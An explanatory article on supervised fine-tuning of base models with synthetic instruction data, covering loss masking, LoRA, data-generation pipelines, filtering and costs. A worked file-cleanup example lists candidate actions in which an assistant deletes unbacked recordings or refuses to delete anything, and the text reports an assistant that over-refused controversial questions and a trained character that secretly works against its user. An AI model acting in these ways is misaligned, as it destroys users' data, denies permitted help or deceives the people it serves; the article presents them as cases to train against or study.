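# Supervised fine-tuning of base language models on synthetic instruction data: cost, failure modes and generalisation

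## Base models, training examples and the fine-tuning objective

A base language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. Its training text is a vast collection of web pages, books, academic papers and code. The model can continue almost any passage, but developers have not yet trained it to answer requests. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual next step. Developers collect pairs of an input and the response they want, then adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make those responses more probable.

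People wrote many of the early examples by hand. By October 2026, according to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), SFT data consisted mostly of synthetic chat, meaning dialogues written by a language model. The model that writes the responses is called the teacher, the model that learns from them is the student, and the prompt-response pairs are synthetic instruction data. A response can be a chat answer, a tool call, a refusal or a move in a game, so "input-action example" is a good general name for one training item, which pairs a situation with what the model should do in it.

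### What a base model does with a request

A base model given the line "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" may well continue with "Give me a recipe for cake". Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, use this example to explain that instruction training must get the model to treat the line as something to carry out rather than a pattern to extend. The continuation is a reasonable guess because web pages contain lists of questions, as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out, and in such a list the most likely thing after a question is another question.

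Other failures look more like answers. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, said that the base model GPT-3, asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might go on to the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. A base model can also give a wrong answer because it imitates its training text well. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, note that good textbooks print incorrect solutions to explain the mistake, and they found such passages in an open pretraining corpus. A model trained on this text can continue "Answer:" with a wrong option and then explain why it is wrong.

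So bad replies from a base model are weak evidence about what the model can do, though they do show how rarely an untuned model is useful. Hewitt and colleagues had a language model compare answers from the base model Llama-2-7B and an instruction-tuned version, and the base model won 2.4% of the comparisons.

### Tokens, probabilities and decoding

Language models read and write tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, has 151,936 entries. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a score for every entry, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. Software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again for the next one.

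The decoding method is the rule for picking the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. It is repeatable, but because it considers only one step at a time, the sentence it produces may not be the most probable sentence overall. The alternative is to draw a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and the software divides the model's scores by it before converting them to probabilities. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1, they have probabilities of about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5, and about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1, so "temperature zero" in practice means greedy decoding.

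### One training example, written out

Before training, software converts each input-action example into a single sequence of tokens. A chat template adds markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. An end token closes the answer, and when the model generates this token in use, the software stops generating text. Examples in a batch must have equal length, so the software extends the shorter ones with padding tokens.

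Here is the question "Capital of France?" with the answer "Paris." The split into tokens is simplified, and the markers are written as words. The loss mask beneath the tokens has a 1 for each token that counts toward the loss and a 0 for the rest.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | user marker | Capital | of | France | ? | assistant marker | Paris | . | end token | padding | padding |
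| Loss mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The model still reads the tokens masked with a 0, including the question and both markers, and its prediction of "Paris" depends on them, but its predictions of those tokens don't count towards the loss. At each position the model predicts the next token, so at position 6 it predicts the token at position 7, and at position 8 it predicts the end token. The end token has a 1 because the model needs to learn when to stop, and a mistake in the mask or the template can leave a tuned model generating text past the end of its answer.

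Excluding the prompt from the loss is a convention, and software handles it differently for different kinds of data. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used open-source training tool, describes a loss that always excludes padding. When the data comes as prompt-completion pairs, the loss also excludes the prompt by default. For multi-turn conversations, users can turn on a mask that limits the loss to the assistant's turns.

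When the model is in use, the software writes the template up to and including the assistant marker, and the model continues from there. It is still predicting the next token, as before. Chan and colleagues explain that the markers are strings the model is unlikely to have met in pretraining, and that in the fine-tuning data a successful response always follows the assistant marker. After enough examples, a successful response becomes the probable continuation at that point. The response can still be only partly successful. In a sample that Hugging Face prints from a small Qwen model after SFT, the prompt asks for the capital of France in one word, and the model answers correctly but in a complete sentence.

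### The objective

SFT minimises a quantity called the loss. For one example it is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t\,:\,m_t = 1} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for the input with its markers, y_t for the answer token at position t, and y_{<t} for the answer tokens before it. The mask m_t selects which of the correct answer tokens count towards the loss. The loss is the negative of the sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to those tokens.

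Three tokens of the answer in the table count toward the loss. Suppose the base model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6, the full stop 0.9 and the end token only 0.05, since web text rarely breaks off after one short sentence. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 0.511, 0.105 and 2.996, which add up to a loss of 3.612. Because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, the loss is also the negative logarithm of the whole answer's probability, 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.027. More than four fifths of the loss comes from the end token, so in this example the model mostly has to learn when to stop. If training raises that probability alone to 0.9, the loss drops to 0.722.

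Hewitt and colleagues average the loss across the examples in a dataset. Hugging Face's tool logs the average per counted token, which here would be 1.204 before training. An optimiser computes how a small change in each weight would alter the loss for a batch of examples, moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, then repeats this with the next batch.

The formula conditions every prediction on the correct earlier tokens. When the model predicts the end token, the preceding answer is "Paris.", even if the model would have generated something else. In use, there is no reference answer, so each prediction depends on the model's own earlier output, including any mistakes.

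### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

In full fine-tuning, the optimiser can change every weight in the model, so the result is a new set of weights as large as the original.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) credits the method to Hu and colleagues (2022). For a chosen weight matrix W, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B and A, and uses W + BA in place of W, usually with a fixed scaling factor on the product. The inner dimension shared by B and A, called the rank, limits how complicated the change can be. With a rank of 16 and a W of 4,096 by 4,096, B and A together hold about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W, which is why LoRA needs less memory. The loss, template and mask are the same as in full fine-tuning.

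### Where SFT stands in a training pipeline

SFT is normally the first of several training stages after pretraining. This order goes back at least to InstructGPT, the tuned version of GPT-3. As *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes, OpenAI first fine-tuned the model on good answers written by hired labellers. Labellers then ranked pairs of model outputs, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict their preferences. Finally, OpenAI used the second model's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which the fine-tuned model generates its own answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely.

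Many developers now put direct preference optimisation (DPO) between SFT and reinforcement learning. DPO trains directly on pairs of a better and a worse response, raising the probability of the better one relative to the other, without a separate reward model. *WildTrace* (2026) describes SFT, then DPO, as the typical order. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) uses this order for the Allen Institute for AI's open models, with reinforcement learning last. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) also starts with SFT, but follows it with on-policy distillation, in which the student model generates a response and a teacher model supplies its own probabilities for each token, given the text the student has generated so far.

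This order of training stages is mostly a convention. *Limite 1B* (2026) puts distillation and DPO first, then alternates short rounds of SFT with reinforcement learning, partly because long reinforcement learning runs had become unstable. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT. Ettinger and colleagues released a variant of Olmo 3 trained in the same way.

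### "Base" as a matter of degree

Models released as base models have now often had some instruction training, although the definition of a base model assumes none. Many developers add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and post-training, with less data than the first and more than the second. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) lists instruction-formatted text among its usual ingredients, and *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) finds that a growing number of mainstream models include it.

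Olmo 3 Base was trained on many instructions and answers before fine-tuning, as its developers' published recipe shows. About 6% of its 100 billion midtraining tokens are instruction data and a further 8% or so are synthetic reasoning traces, both included to prepare the model for later stages. In a test on an intermediate mixture, including both kinds raised the base model's average score from 48.8 to 50.7. Ettinger and colleagues left out the chat template's special tokens, which surround instructions and answers in later training. When they included these tokens in a trial run, the base model began to emit them in ordinary use, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the scoring software could no longer find the answers. With the same template written in ordinary text, the score fell only to 46.02.

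Some researchers have built pretraining itself around such data. In *Instruction Pre-Training*, Cheng, Gu and colleagues (2024) used a 7-billion-parameter model to write 200 million instruction-response pairs from web documents, then mixed them into a pretraining corpus of about 100 billion tokens. Their model improved faster during instruction tuning than an ordinarily pretrained one. *FineInstructions* (2026) trained 1.8-billion-parameter models from the start on instructions and answers in a simple template, so the term "base model" hardly fits them.

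*Comprehensive Study of Bilingual and Multi-category Instruction Pre-training* (Kodama and Oda, 2026), a paper from the EACL computational linguistics conference, tests how much difference the share of instruction data in pretraining makes. Kodama and Oda assembled 130 million instruction-response pairs in English and Japanese, between 92 and 95 billion tokens depending on the tokeniser. They then continued the pretraining of four models of 1.2 to 1.8 billion parameters on mixtures with different shares of pairs and raw text. As in ordinary pretraining, the loss covered the instructions as well as the responses. The developers of two of the models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, had not disclosed their pretraining data, so Kodama and Oda did not know whether it already contained instructions. Partly for this reason, they trained their own model on 15.6 trillion mostly English tokens for comparison.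 Finally, they gave every model the same SFT on about a million examples.

On MT-Bench, a conversation test that a stronger model grades out of ten, scores rose with the share of pairs, with or without SFT afterwards. The largest gain came between 0% and 20%, and scores levelled off at around 80%. On English coding questions, models that had continued training on raw text alone scored 2.82 after SFT. Models that had trained on an even mixture of coding, general, mathematical and reasoning pairs scored 4.65 after SFT, which had raised their score by only 17%. This implies they scored roughly 4 before SFT, well above the raw-text models' score after it. SFT improved the same models' reasoning scores more, by 26% in English and 36% in Japanese.

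These are small models, and a model did the grading. Kodama and Oda also ran a 13-billion-parameter model, which scored higher throughout. They held the share of pairs at about 60%, so the run does not measure how much the pairs contributed at that size. The SFT responses also came to only about 0.4 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the instruction data that came before them.

When developers don't disclose a base model's pretraining corpus, researchers can only infer what it contained from the model's behaviour. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 mathematics questions with no template and used another model to classify each output as an attempted answer or a continuation of the text. The Qwen2.5 models attempted an answer every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base did so least often, and Liu and colleagues call it a nearly pure base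 model. On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2 with the bare question, 26.5 with Qwen's own chat template and 0.0 with the template from DeepSeek-R1. Liu and colleagues suspect that its developers pretrained it on questions and answers joined into plain text, which would make it resemble a fine-tuned model before any fine-tuning.

This complicates any experiment that credits a change in behaviour to a small amount of SFT, since pretraining may already have taught the model part of that behaviour. Hewitt and colleagues therefore ran their main experiments on both Llama-2-7B, whose pretraining data they could not check, and OLMo-7B-Feb2024, a weaker model whose developers had not deliberately included any instruction data.

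## How synthetic instruction data is generated and filtered

Fine-tuning requires thousands of inputs, each with an acceptable response, and having people write them is slow and expensive. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) used the base model GPT-3 to generate nearly all of the inputs and responses, starting from a small handwritten set. Several later methods change only one part of this process.

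### Self-Instruct, step by step

Wang and colleagues and their lab-mates wrote 175 tasks by hand. Each has an instruction and one instance, meaning an input (which can be empty) with its output. These tasks form the initial pool, and software then repeats five steps:

1. It draws eight instructions from the pool, six handwritten and two machine-written, and puts them in a prompt as examples. GPT-3 writes new instructions in the same vein.
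2. GPT-3 decides whether each new instruction is a classification task, where the output is one of a few labels. The prompt for this shows 12 classification tasks and 19 others.
3. GPT-3 writes instances. For most tasks it writes the input and then the output. For classification tasks it writes the label first and then an input to fit it.
4. Filters remove repetitive and malformed material.
5. The surviving instructions join the pool, where later rounds can draw on them.

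The first step relies on a base model's tendency to continue a list of requests. For classification tasks, the model generates the label before the input to correct a bias. When GPT-3 generated the inputs first, they mostly fit one label. For example, a task about spotting grammatical errors came mostly with correct sentences.

A new instruction enters the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every instruction already there is below 0.7. ROUGE-L measures shared wording. In its usual form it is

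$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

where m and n are the lengths of the two texts in words, and L is the length of the longest series of words that both contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. "Write a poem about the sea" and "Write a poem about the ocean" share five words out of six, which gives 0.83, so the filter would reject whichever came later. "Compose verses on the ocean" shares only "the" with the first version. It scores 0.18 and gets through, although it asks for much the same thing.

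Other rules drop instructions that mention images or graphs, which GPT-3 could not process, and instructions that are too long or too short. They also drop exact duplicates, instances with the same input but different outputs, and outputs that repeat the input.

The loop produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 instances. One of the researchers then checked 200 of the instructions, with one instance for each. Of these, 92% described a valid task, 79% had a suitable input, and 58% had a correct and acceptable output. All three were true of 54%.

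Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on this data anyway. On 119 research tasks it had not trained on, the similarity of its outputs to the reference answers, measured by ROUGE-L on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 6.8 to 39.9. The first public version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human-written data, scored 40.8. The researchers also wrote 252 instructions for everyday uses such as email and programming, and did the grading themselves. When they counted answers with minor flaws as valid, the tuned model came within 5% of that version of InstructGPT. Later versions of InstructGPT did better than both.

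The data worked well even though many of its answers were bad. Wang and colleagues point out that most of the faulty outputs were partly correct or at least in the right format. The untuned GPT-3 had mostly failed by producing irrelevant, repetitive text and not stopping, and training on a wrong answer in the right format can still help with that. Correctness still mattered. When a later InstructGPT model rewrote the outputs for the same inputs, the model trained on them beat the original by 10% in human ratings. Adding more of the original data brought little improvement beyond about 16,000 instructions.

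### A stronger teacher and harder instructions

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, on examples generated by text-davinci-003, a stronger, instruction-tuned model from OpenAI. Self-Instruct, by contrast, had trained GPT-3 on its own output. *Alpaca* used Self-Instruct's 175 handwritten tasks with a simpler pipeline and produced 52,000 examples for under $500. In a blind comparison, the five student authors preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

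That was a small test of single-turn requests, run by the model's own makers. Taori and colleagues also report that Alpaca invented facts more readily than its teacher, for example naming Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. They limited Alpaca to academic research partly because OpenAI's terms of use barred using text-davinci-003 to build competing models.

Many of the instructions in such datasets are easy. *WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, in which ChatGPT rewrites Alpaca's 52,000 instructions over four rounds. For each instruction, the software picks one of six prompts at random. Five make the instruction harder by adding a constraint, deepening the question, making it more specific, requiring more reasoning steps or attaching complicated input such as a block of XML. The sixth produces a new instruction in the same field on a rarer subject. The prompt for adding a constraint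 allows only 10 to 20 extra words, so that difficulty rises gradually.

ChatGPT also writes the responses. The software discards a rewrite in any of four cases:

- ChatGPT judges that it adds nothing to the original.
- The response is under 80 words and contains "sorry".
- The response consists only of punctuation and very common words.
- The new instruction has copied a phrase such as "rewritten prompt" from the prompt that produced it.

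When a rewrite fails, the old instruction goes back into the pool for another attempt. The final set has 250,000 instructions. For a fair comparison with Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 70,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT, the researchers trained WizardLM, a LLaMA model of the same size, on 70,000 of these instructions. Human annotators gave WizardLM a win rate 12.4 percentage points higher than Vicuna's on the project's own test set, which has an unusually large share of hard instructions. The lead was 3.8 points on Vicuna's test set, so much of the advantage depends on how hard the questions are.

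The six prompts are handwritten, and advice for making a coding task harder, such as demanding a faster algorithm, doesn't apply to ordinary conversation. *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (2024) instead has the model list ways to complicate the instruction, plan a rewrite, carry it out and then review the result for anything unreasonable.

### Writing instructions for existing text

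In all these methods a model writes the answers, and its mistakes go into the data. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, instead started from text written by people and used a model to generate the instructions it might answer. They fine-tuned LLaMA on 3,200 human-written instruction-response pairs to predict the instruction from the response, then used this model to write instructions for about 502,000 passages from the web.

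Many of the resulting pairs were poor, since most web text was not written as an answer to an instruction. Li and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of LLaMA on the 3,200 pairs, this time to produce responses from instructions, and had it rate every new pair on a five-point scale. They trained on the best pairs, used the improved model to rate all the pairs again, and kept 41,821 of them, or about 8%. Adding more pairs improved the tuned model only when they were selected this way.

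*FineInstructions* applies the idea to a pretraining corpus, using real questions instead of guessed ones. It starts with about 18 million queries from forums, search engines and chat logs. A small model turns each query into a template by replacing the specifics with labelled blanks, so "diabetes" becomes "a medical or psychological condition". A retrieval model matches templates to documents that could answer them. Another small model fills in the blanks from the document and assembles an answer, at least 80% of which must come directly from the text. To save computation, this model writes only the first and last few words of a long excerpt, and ordinary software copies in the rest. The method produces more than a billion question-answer pairs.

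Copying answers from a source limits what the model can invent, but it also carries over the source's flaws. One sample answer about the effects of diabetes comes from a mailing-list argument about flossing and repeats a misspelt medical term.

### Sampling from a tuned model, and steering it

*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) generates instructions without seed tasks or documents. It gives an instruction-tuned model only the opening of its chat template, up to the point where a user's message would begin. The model then writes a user's message, because that is the most probable continuation. The software adds the assistant marker, and the same model answers. Xu and colleagues found that this works even on models whose developers had masked instructions out of the loss. They suspect that such models retain an implicit memory of instructions from their training, but leave the question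 open.

Magpie used two sizes of Llama-3-Instruct to generate four million instruction-response pairs. It then fine-tuned the base version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 300,000 filtered pairs from the larger model. On AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT model compares answers, the fine-tuned model won 25.1% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo after a correction for length, against 22.9% for Meta's official instruction-tuned version. The same base model won only 7.2% after training on 100,000 Self-Instruct examples written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but 22.0% after training on 300,000 unfiltered Magpie pairs from that model. Self-Instruct's gains had flattened well before 100,000 instructions, so the difference in dataset size probably doesn't account for most of the gap.

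With an empty template, the developer cannot choose the subject of the instructions. More than half of the larger model's instructions were requests for information, and few involved mathematics. *Magpie* partly addresses this with a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, which can describe a chatbot for mathematics or for Chinese speakers.

Persona prompts give finer control by pairing a request, which fixes the skill, with a character description, which varies the subject and point of view. For *Tulu 3* (2024), researchers drew on about 250,000 short descriptions from a collection called Persona Hub. They gave GPT-4o a description, such as "A machine learning researcher focused on neural networks", with a request such as "create a coding problem". They used this method for coding, mathematics and precise instruction following. The instruction-following prompts covered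 the 25 types of constraint in IFEval, a benchmark whose constraints a program can check. A good IFEval score from a model trained on these prompts is therefore weaker evidence that it can follow other types of constraint.

### From written principles to training examples

The methods described so far aim to produce a generally capable assistant. A developer who wants one particular behaviour can start from a written principle and use a model to work out how it applies in each case.

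*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022), from Anthropic, describes an early method in which a model revises its own answers. It started with a model trained on human feedback to be helpful, but not to be harmless, and with prompts that crowdworkers had written to provoke it. Asked for help hacking a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. When prompted to identify anything harmful in its answer, it replied that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. When prompted to rewrite the answer, it advised against the hacking and warned of legal trouble. These steps could be repeated several times, with a different principle drawn at random for each round.

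Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the original prompts and the final revisions. About ten principles replaced the tens of thousands of human harmfulness labels that earlier methods had used. Revisions written after a critique were less harmful than those written without one. This supervised stage mainly prepared the model for the reinforcement learning that followed.

A fuller pipeline also generates the situations, compares several possible actions and filters the results. Suppose a developer wants an assistant with access to a user's files to follow the principle of asking before it does anything it cannot reverse, unless the user has already agreed. The developer writes a few situations by hand and has a teacher model write many more. In one, a user asks the assistant to free up space on a full drive. The drive holds 3 GB of cache files, which programs will rebuild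 as needed, and 40 GB of interview recordings with no backup.

The teacher proposes three actions. In the first, the assistant deletes the recordings and reports that it has freed 40 GB, which breaks the principle. In the second, it refuses to delete anything. In the third, it asks about the recordings and then about each cache file separately. The software keeps the third action as the closest to the principle and prompts the teacher to criticise it. The teacher approves the question about the recordings but marks the questions about the cache files as unnecessary, because the cache is replaceable. In the revised action, the assistant clears the cache, reports that this freed 3 GB, and asks whether a copy of the recordings exists before it touches them.

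Filters then check that the deletion command is valid and names only the cache. A judge model compares the action with the principle, and a similarity check looks for near-copies elsewhere in the dataset. The software removes the principle, the other candidates and the critique from the finished training item, leaving only the situation and the revised action, so that the student learns to act this way without being given the principle.

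If every situation in the dataset looked like this one, the student could simply learn to ask a question whenever deletion comes up. The developer also needs situations that differ in the detail that matters:

| Change to the situation | Action wanted |
|---|---|
| None: the recordings have no backup and the user has not mentioned them | Clear the cache, then ask about the recordings |
| The user has named the recordings and agreed to lose them | Delete them without asking again |
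| The drive keeps deleted files for 30 days | Delete them and say how to restore them |
| The user only asks how deletion works | Explain, and leave the files alone |

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, used a related pipeline to give models a personality. They wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each of eleven characters, including a humorous one, a sarcastic one and one that secretly works against the user. For each statement, they wrote several prompts likely to bring out the trait and had Llama 3.3 70B write more in the same style. They also added prompts from LIMA, a set of 1,000 hand-picked examples.

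The teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, answered these prompts with the character's statements in its system prompt, along with an instruction not to reveal or comment on its traits. The student answered without either. DPO then trained the student, again without the system prompt, to prefer the teacher's answers to its own. The students were small instruction-tuned models rather than base models, so they could already hold a conversation.

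SFT came next, on 12,000 texts that the student had produced after DPO. It generated 10,000 of them by answering ten prompts about itself, a thousand times each. When asked for a Wikipedia-style biography, the easygoing version of Llama wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and listed eight principles that guided it. The other 2,000 texts were ten-turn conversations between two copies of the model. Maiya and colleagues found these far more varied in style than the self-descriptions, and including them improved the tuned model's writing. Shorter conversations lacked creativity, and longer ones tended to become too esoteric to follow.

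The method used by Maiya and colleagues has three stages (writing the statements, DPO and SFT), and filtering is not one of them. Instead, they tested early versions of the trained models and reworded the statements where the results were not as intended. This can correct a misleading statement, but it doesn't remove individual bad examples.

### What filters catch and what they miss

Rules about length, keywords and repetition remove malformed items with little computation, but they don't test whether an answer is true, so 42% of the outputs in Self-Instruct's audit were still unacceptable after filtering. A judge model can do better, though how much better depends on the raw data. When Li and colleagues paired web passages with guessed instructions, training on the pairs gave steady improvement if a judge model selected them and none otherwise.

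Filtering helped less, and less consistently, when a tuned model had written the answers or another model had already matched questions to documents. Xu and colleagues' filters raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 21.7% to 25.1% with data from the larger Llama. With data from the smaller one, the score rose only from 22.0% to 22.7%, and the score on another benchmark fell slightly. *FineInstructions* kept only pairs that a judge model scored at least 4 out of 5. On a corpus of 300 billion tokens, a model trained on the filtered pairs won 61% of comparisons with one trained on unfiltered pairs. On a corpus of 23 billion tokens, it won 46.5%, slightly worse than without the filter.

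A judge model is also bad at catching errors that it would make itself. A program can directly check mathematics, code and constraints such as a word limit, but no such program exists for most advice or for matters of tact.

Near-duplicates are easier to find if the measure suits them. ROUGE-L misses paraphrases, such as the two requests for a poem about the ocean. To detect these, Xu and colleagues converted each instruction into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and measured the distance to its nearest neighbour. In *FineInstructions*, no template accounts for more than 0.09% of the instructions, but in a set of 1.08 billion that still allows about 970,000 uses of the same template.

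These similarity checks compare instructions, so they don't catch responses that all begin alike. Three sample answers in *FineInstructions* open by restating the question: "To write a medical note", "Diabetes has several effects", "To create a GraphQL schema". Each opening is reasonable, so a judge that sees one pair at a time has no reason to reject it. The repetition shows up only in a count of opening words across the whole dataset, which is quick to run. Evol-Instruct's search for leaked phrases such as "rewritten prompt" works across any number of items, but it finds only phrases that its designers thought of beforehand.

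A filter only removes examples, so it can't supply cases that the generated data lacks. Llama 3 trained on Magpie's filtered data from the larger model scored 47.9% on the GSM8K mathematics problems, against 71.7% for Meta's official version. The score rose to 63.1% after Xu and colleagues added another 150,000 generated instructions in mathematics, coding and reasoning. Filters can also create gaps. Evol-Instruct's rule against short responses containing "sorry" removes tasks that were too hard for ChatGPT, but it also removes brief, polite refusals, so a developer who wanted to teach refusals would have to drop it.

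Synthetic data meant to teach a behaviour is most likely to lack examples of when the student model should not show it. A similar problem arose in Anthropic's earlier work with human feedback, where crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. The resulting assistant often refused questions that were merely controversial, and it could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request.

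The problem should be fixed during generation, and Self-Instruct's treatment of classification tasks is a good model. The developer chooses each action first, including "go ahead without asking", and then has the teacher write situations that call for it, so that every action gets its share of the examples. *FineInstructions* does something similar when training the model that fills in its templates. About 5% of the examples pair a template with a document that cannot answer it, and the correct output is null.

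## Compute, money and training settings

The training run is usually the cheapest part of a small fine-tuning project. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 short examples costs a few dollars in compute. Most of the money goes on generating the data and repeating the run with different settings.

### Operations per token

In the forward pass, the model multiplies each weight by an input number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per weight for every token. The backward pass computes how the loss would change with the layer's inputs, so that the error signal can reach earlier layers, and that takes two more. It also computes how the loss would change with the weight itself, which the optimiser needs to update it, and that takes another two. Training a model with P weights on D tokens therefore takes about

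$$C \approx 6PD$$

operations. D counts every token in every epoch, meaning every pass through the dataset. It includes prompt tokens that the loss mask excludes, since the model still reads them. The formula leaves out the part of attention that compares tokens with one another, which can be significant when the inputs are long.

LoRA freezes the original weights, so the computer can skip the last two of the six operations. It must still pass the error signal back through the frozen weights to reach the adapters (the small added matrices) in earlier layers. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) calculates the savings for a square weight matrix with N rows. Full fine-tuning takes 3N² multiply-and-add steps per token, and LoRA with rank R takes 2N² + 6NR. With N at 4,096 and R at 16, LoRA takes 67% as many steps as full fine-tuning.

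### Memory

LoRA saves far more memory than computation. AdamW, the usual optimiser, keeps two running averages for each weight it trains, and most software stores these at higher precision than the weights themselves. A common arrangement uses the following number of bytes per parameter:

| Stored in memory | Trained weight | Frozen weight |
|---|---|---|
| Working copy, 16-bit | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 | 0 |
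| Precise copy for updates, 32-bit | 4 | 0 |
| AdamW's two averages, 32-bit | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 2 |

At 16 bytes per parameter, full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 128 GB of GPU memory. With LoRA, the frozen weights take 16 GB. Rank-16 adapters on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B have about 44 million parameters, by Thinking Machines Lab's counts, and add 0.7 GB at the same 16 bytes each. Both methods also need memory for the intermediate results of the forward pass, which grow with batch size and example length. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 GB, so the LoRA run fits on one. The full run needs at least two, unless the developer uses a more compact optimiser or moves some of the data to the computer's main memory.

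### A worked run

Take 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each and train for three epochs. That comes to 15 million tokens, and for an 8-billion-parameter model

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (15 \times 10^6) = 7.2 \times 10^{17}$$

operations. An H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% of that speed, the run takes half an hour of GPU time. Pretraining the same model on 15 trillion tokens would take a million times as many operations.

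Forty per cent of peak speed is a good result, and small runs often do much worse. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) timed runs on a machine with eight H200s, GPUs with the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory. The runs reached between a few per cent of peak speed and the low teens, partly because they split even a 0.6-billion-parameter model across all eight GPUs. LoRA needs a third fewer operations than full fine-tuning, but it took almost the same time per update. At 10% of peak speed, the worked example takes two hours.

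H100 rental prices vary even for a single provider. Together AI's *Instant Clusters* page lists $2.99 an hour on demand, while GPU Cost's *Together AI GPU rental pricing* (2026) gave $4.79 for June and Morph's *Together AI Pricing* (2026) gave $3.99 for July. At these prices, the run costs $1.50 to $2.40 at 40% of peak speed and $6 to $10 at 10%.

Hosted services charge by the token instead. CostBench's *Together AI Fine-tuning Pricing 2026* (2026) lists $0.48 per million training tokens for LoRA on models of up to 16 billion parameters and $0.54 for full fine-tuning, so this run would cost $7.20 or $8.10. Tinker, Thinking Machines Lab's training service, raised its price for Qwen3-8B to $0.44 per million in July, according to Beam (2026), or $6.60 for the run. These prices are several times the cost of a rented GPU that is used efficiently and about the same as one that is used badly. Model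 size affects the price more than the choice of provider does. Fireworks, another hosted service, charges from $0.50 per million tokens for the smallest models to $10 for those above 300 billion parameters, according to Runpod, so training on the same examples would cost $150 for the largest models.

### The rest of the bill

Providers also charge for the teacher model by the token, and it has to write more examples than the student will train on. Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *SEDI-INSTRUCT*, found that Self-Instruct has to generate 24,000 instructions to keep 10,000, because its similarity filter and other rules reject the rest. eesel AI's *A complete guide to Together AI pricing in 2026* (2026) lists Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, at $1.20 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. At those prices, 24,000 drafts would cost about $83 if each took 1,000 input tokens and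 500 output tokens.

The developer will probably need more than one attempt to get the settings right. The table below allows for 12 extra runs to compare settings and three failed runs, all at $0.48 per million tokens. It assumes Kimi K2.6 grades 500 test answers from each of the 13 working models, reading 1,000 tokens and writing 200 per answer. Together AI charges separately for hosting a tuned model, according to its *Pricing* page, so the evaluation cost also includes ten minutes on a dedicated H100 per model, at GPU Cost's figure of $6.49 an hour.

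| Item | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $7 | 3% |
| 12 runs to compare settings | $86 | 38% |
| Three failed runs | $22 | 10% |
| Teacher | $83 | 37% |
| Evaluation | $28 | 12% |
| Total | $226 | |

The teacher and the comparison of settings cost about the same here, but the teacher's cost is harder to predict. A model that reasons before answering might write another 2,000 tokens per draft, which the provider bills as output. The teacher would then cost $299 and be the largest expense. The pipeline in the file-deletion example, with three candidate actions, a critique and a revision, would also multiply the cost. A cheaper teacher is Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing* page lists at $0.30 for input and $1.00 for output. It would reduce the teacher's cost to $19.

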